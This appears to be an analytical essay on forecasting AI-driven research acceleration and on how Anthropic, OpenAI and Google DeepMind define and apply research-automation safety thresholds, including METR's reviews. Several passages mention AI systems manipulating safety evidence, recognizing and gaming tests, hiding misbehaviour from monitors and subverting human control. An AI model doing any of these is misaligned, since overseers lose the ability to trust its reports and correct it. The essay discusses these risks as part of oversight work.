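Short-range forecasts have also done better than Todd's title suggests. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

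Todd's table does not include the speed of AI research. The closest test of forecasts about that is METR's first trial, in which economists and machine-learning experts predicted that AI would save developers a lot of time, but the developers worked more slowly with it. Forecasts from the same period therefore underestimated benchmark results and overestimated how much AI helped experienced developers. Raising every forecast about AI to correct the first error would make the second worse.

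Mathematics shows that benchmark progress can carry over to real research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap could still be wide in AI research, where results are less clearly right or wrong than proofs and can take months of GPU time to check.

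Forecasts of research speed also depend on what companies and governments choose to do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026 mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. The AI Futures Project now avoids this problem by forecasting what happens if companies go as fast as they technically can. A deliberate slowdown would therefore not prove its model wrong, but would make it harder to check.

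### Tracking research tasks one by one

All these forecasts have to extrapolate from something easy to measure to the work of an AI researcher. Epoch AI published its list of research tasks to help forecasters do this. Epoch notes that fine-tuning a small language model is very different from running five projects at once in a million-line codebase with no clear standard for success.

Epoch drew up its list of over 60 tasks from earlier research and brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers watching training runs and keeping large computer clusters working and models available to users. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that needs research taste, because people disagree most about that.

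On Epoch's 0-to-5 scale, 0 means AI adds nothing to a task, 1 means it is occasionally convenient, such as for looking something up, and 2 means it gives meaningful help while a person still does most of the work. Epoch's staff rated the tasks by judgement and did not test a model on each one.

The list is useful even without exact ratings. When a benchmark score rises, forecasters can check which parts of the job the benchmark covers and which it misses. Survey designers can ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, and companies can sort their records of AI use by task, as Anthropic did.

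The steps on the rating scale are not equal, so averaging the ratings and extending the line can mislead. A task that goes from 0 to 1 takes about as long as before, while one that goes from 4 to 5 no longer needs a supervisor. An average of 4 could mean that AI leads every task, or that it does four fifths of them alone and is useless for the rest. A company would still need people for every task in the first case, but only for the remaining fifth in the second, though those tasks may hold up everything else.

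Epoch points out that nobody knows which tasks AI must automate before research speeds up dramatically. Some current tasks may become unnecessary. For example, AI systems might not need to write each other memos about their results. New tasks will also appear, and AI might make progress in ways so unlike human research that a list of human tasks would miss most of it. Someone would have to keep revising the list, and each revision makes it harder to compare ratings from one year to the next.

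## Company safety thresholds and the evidence used to apply them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for research automation, which are levels of ability or speed at which they plan to take stronger precautions. The companies also want models with these abilities, because a model that can do AI research is very valuable to them.

### What each threshold counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which doesn't require a model to replace anyone. It has four conditions:

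1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. That rate is also double the fastest one Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring, compute or general productivity.
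4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined effect of nine times the compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an effect of 81 times. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who were twice as productive would make efficiency improve only about 1.5 times as fast, and overall progress in this example would be about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

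In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI requires strong protection against theft of the model at High, and would halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

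As of February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one capability level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It had another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The company recommends a level of security for each.

Greenblatt's constants allow a rough comparison of the speed-based thresholds. The table is based on the assumptions that an assistant contributes as much as the researcher it helps and that compute for experiments is fixed.

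| Threshold | Increase in research labour | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 5 times | 2 times |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | 5 times | 2 times |
| OpenAI, Critical (a generation in a fifth of the time) | 34 times | 5 times |

The last row extrapolates the formula a long way, and the companies use different baselines, but the thresholds are clearly far apart. A company could be well past OpenAI's High level and still short of a doubling, so "no threshold crossed" can mean very different things at different companies.

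The evidence companies use also measures something different from what their thresholds define. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that the model was below its High threshold, using tests that included SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench. Those tests measure what a model can do alone, while High is defined by how much a model helps researchers. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026, had not reached its thresholds for AI research either. Much more evidence is public for Anthropic.

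### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with two baselines, and a company's pace can be twice one baseline without being twice the other. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much with research.

| Situation | Pace this year without AI help | Actual pace | Compared with the old pace | Compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
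| AI makes up for a slowdown | 5 | 10 | 1 times | 2 times |
| Hiring causes most of the increase | 16 | 20 | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| AI causes the whole increase | 10 | 20 | 2 times | 2 times |

Only the last case passes both comparisons. Anthropic considered the first case when it revised the policy in July 2026 and decided that it should not count. It reasoned that if other factors keep slowing research as much as AI speeds it up, the pace will stay constant, whereas the threshold is supposed to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. Anthropic admitted that this has been hard to define.

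That is a sensible way to detect a runaway loop, but it misses some of the risk. AI accounts for half of the progress at the company in the first row, and staff there might already struggle to check everything the AI does, even though models are improving no faster than before.

The second baseline is the fastest extended pace, which is higher than the average pace unless progress was perfectly steady. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before compares their progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best stretch without much AI help was 10% faster than that average, the speedup by the policy's standard would be about 1.8 times.

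### What changes when Anthropic crosses the threshold

Anthropic separates the precautions it plans to take itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. Its own plan at this threshold is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on securing its models against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by either people or AI systems;
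- test its models systematically for bad behaviour, partly by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress and findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic did some of this before it crossed the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met a version of the fourth goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system for attacking its safeguards. That goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison with outsiders used the biological weapons filters.

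The industry recommendations are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including the company's own chief executive and users backed by major governments, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. By that stage AI may be producing much of the safety evidence, so Anthropic says the developer should consider, as part of its argument, whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

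However, Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard by itself. It worries that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. It therefore commits to delaying development in only two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses the lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

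The situation in between seems most likely, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but this is a weaker commitment. Crossing the threshold therefore brings more security work, monitoring and disclosure, but doesn't automatically stop anything. OpenAI's Critical level triggers a firmer response but requires a much larger acceleration.

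### The February report and METR's first review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and called Claude Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

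METR began its review on 6 March and published it in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the months people had used the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

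Besides having a small sample and leading questions, the survey asked whether AI could replace an employee, and that question could miss a large speedup. METR pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become enormously faster.

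METR also wanted a better argument for using AI research as a stand-in for other fields. Anthropic's threshold is meant to cover any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic assesses only AI research because models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to measure. METR thought AI research would probably be automated first, but Anthropic had not provided evidence for this.

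METR wrote two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to correct its report. In the original, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR removed that objection from the updated version in anticipation of the correction. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version, but it did not remove anything. For METR's November review, Anthropic could only redact confidential information.

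The evidence that reassured METR took months to accumulate, and Anthropic had a stronger model before the review was finished. The review explicitly excludes that model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's April system card, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration from AI was well below twofold. It attributed the model's unusually large gains to human research, but was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model. According to hugobowne's notes on the card, in *Section 2*, Anthropic still considered catastrophic risk low, although this required judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

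### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and described models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic now said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

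METR saw the unredacted version, which was less reassuring about the speed. Brinsa reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2 and that Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

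In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. METR was not accusing Anthropic of hiding a clear crossing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

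Anthropic's public statement accurately described its best guess, though the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but it believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

But the statement gave readers little idea of how close the company was. "Less than a factor of 2" could mean 1.1 or 1.97, which would need different levels of preparation. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also too small to measure. On Anthropic's capability index, which used to rise about 13.6 points a year, it would amount to 0.4 points over a year, well within the margin of error.

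A company that needs to act at a threshold of 2 therefore can't wait for a measurement that shows it has passed 2. It could instead publish the probability that it has passed the threshold, and begin its precautions when that probability reaches, say, 20%. Whether the central estimate was 1.9 or 2.1 would also matter much less.

METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered. If models were improving at twice the old rate, they made as much progress in those 16 weeks as they would have made in more than seven months at the old rate. An outside review might have come sooner. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested one but had not.

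### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's conclusion changed within days of METR's review. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors, and Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
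- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a particular model, while the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

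Cotra had concluded a few days earlier, from METR's public assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is true if progress is compared only with the earlier pace. The threshold is harder to cross when progress is compared with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. METR's estimates imply that AI made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With everything else unchanged, Anthropic's models would have had to improve 2.4 times as fast as before to cross the threshold on this second comparison.

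The 1.7 figure would be higher if it counted AI's help before October 2025. METR also thought a threefold pace was possible, and that pace would pass both comparisons if AI's share of the increase were the same. The policy's wording and METR's numbers are imprecise enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October.

Anthropic did not have to settle that question because it counted what it expected. This helps because a doubling in the pace of progress takes a long time to show up in test scores. If the pace suddenly doubled, models would be 5.8 points above the old trend after about five months. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend in April, but the next public model was back near it. A company that waited for clear evidence of a lasting change would spend much of a year at the new speed before it acted.

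The disadvantage of using a company's private expectations is that outsiders can examine them less easily than past scores. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met sooner, but a company could use the same discretion to decide that its next models would probably fall just short.

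It is also unclear which obligations now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If the threshold has been met by the company's overall progress and by models that do not exist yet, there may be no current model that qualifies as "highly capable".

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's plan at the threshold does not require such a pause. Holding back a release also does not necessarily slow research, because employees can use unreleased models. In August, Anthropic had said it would not release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best Mythos model, but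 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### Metrics to monitor before a crossing

A threshold is either met or not, and the evidence for it may come late. Chan and colleagues argue that companies should continuously track how much of their research AI has automated and how this affects progress and oversight. Their proposed metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which an AI system subverts human control.

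Capital's share of research spending should rise as AI replaces people. If a company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on chips and other capital, the share is 75%. If it then raises capital spending to $11 billion to get more work from AI, with staff costs unchanged, the share rises to 85%. This figure comes from accounts rather than impressions. But it would also rise if the company bought the chips for larger training runs, so the spending has to be broken down by what the chips are used for.

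Data on how researchers spend their time would narrow Kwa's wide range of estimates, which are based on Anthropic's code output. The data could also show whether people still check AI's work. If a company's agents ran five times as many experiments while its staff spent the same number of hours reviewing them, each experiment would get a fifth of the review time on average.

Incident counts are the most direct evidence about safety but the hardest to interpret. A company that searches its logs more carefully will find more incidents, and a falling count could mean its models behave better or hide misbehaviour better. The count is more useful when reported with the number of actions the company examined and how often its monitors catch planted test cases.

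METR made similar recommendations in May, asking Anthropic to track algorithmic efficiency and spending on the different inputs to research, because these might give earlier warning than a staff survey. None of these metrics has an obvious level at which a company should stop. They are useful for showing why the pace has changed, which is the part of Anthropic's threshold that has caused the most trouble.

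### Capability tests, measured speedup or both

A company can apply a threshold based on capability tests before it relies on a model. Outsiders can repeat the tests, and nobody has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Capability tests can also reveal a danger from theft that a threshold based only on the company's own speedup would miss. A company short of chips might gain little speed from an excellent automated researcher, but a government that stole the model and had plenty of chips could gain much more.

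Tests stop being reassuring once models score near the maximum, which happened at Anthropic long before the company believed its models could replace its researchers. A test of full replacement also comes too late if partial automation is enough to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to recognize and manipulate tests, which would make low scores less reassuring.

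Measured speedup is closer to the danger than benchmark scores are. It includes gains from any kind of AI help, including kinds no test designer thought of, and excludes impressive abilities that turn out not to matter. But speedup can only be measured after it happens, and the measurement relies on data that only the company has and requires a judgement about what caused the change. A company could also stay below the threshold because something else was slowing it down.

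Limited compute could make a doubling impossible. If a compute bottleneck limits research to 2.2 times its old speed, and methods account for two thirds of progress, overall progress could not exceed about 1.8 times the old pace. AI could then do all of the research without triggering a threshold set at twice the old pace.

There is good reason to use both kinds of threshold, as all three companies do in some form. Suppose a capability test and a speedup measurement each have a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. A company that acts when either is positive will miss 9% of dangers and have false alarms 19% of the time. If it waits for both to be positive, false alarms fall to 1%, but it misses 51% of dangers. In practice, combining them helps less than this, because both kinds of evidence rely partly on benchmarks and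 so their errors are related.

Which rule is better depends on how disruptive the precaution is. Better logs and an outside review are much less disruptive than a year's delay, so it makes sense to start them when either measure looks worrying, and to require stronger evidence for a halt. Anthropic's policy allows for this by suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the same precautions, but it does not yet define any such thresholds for automated research.
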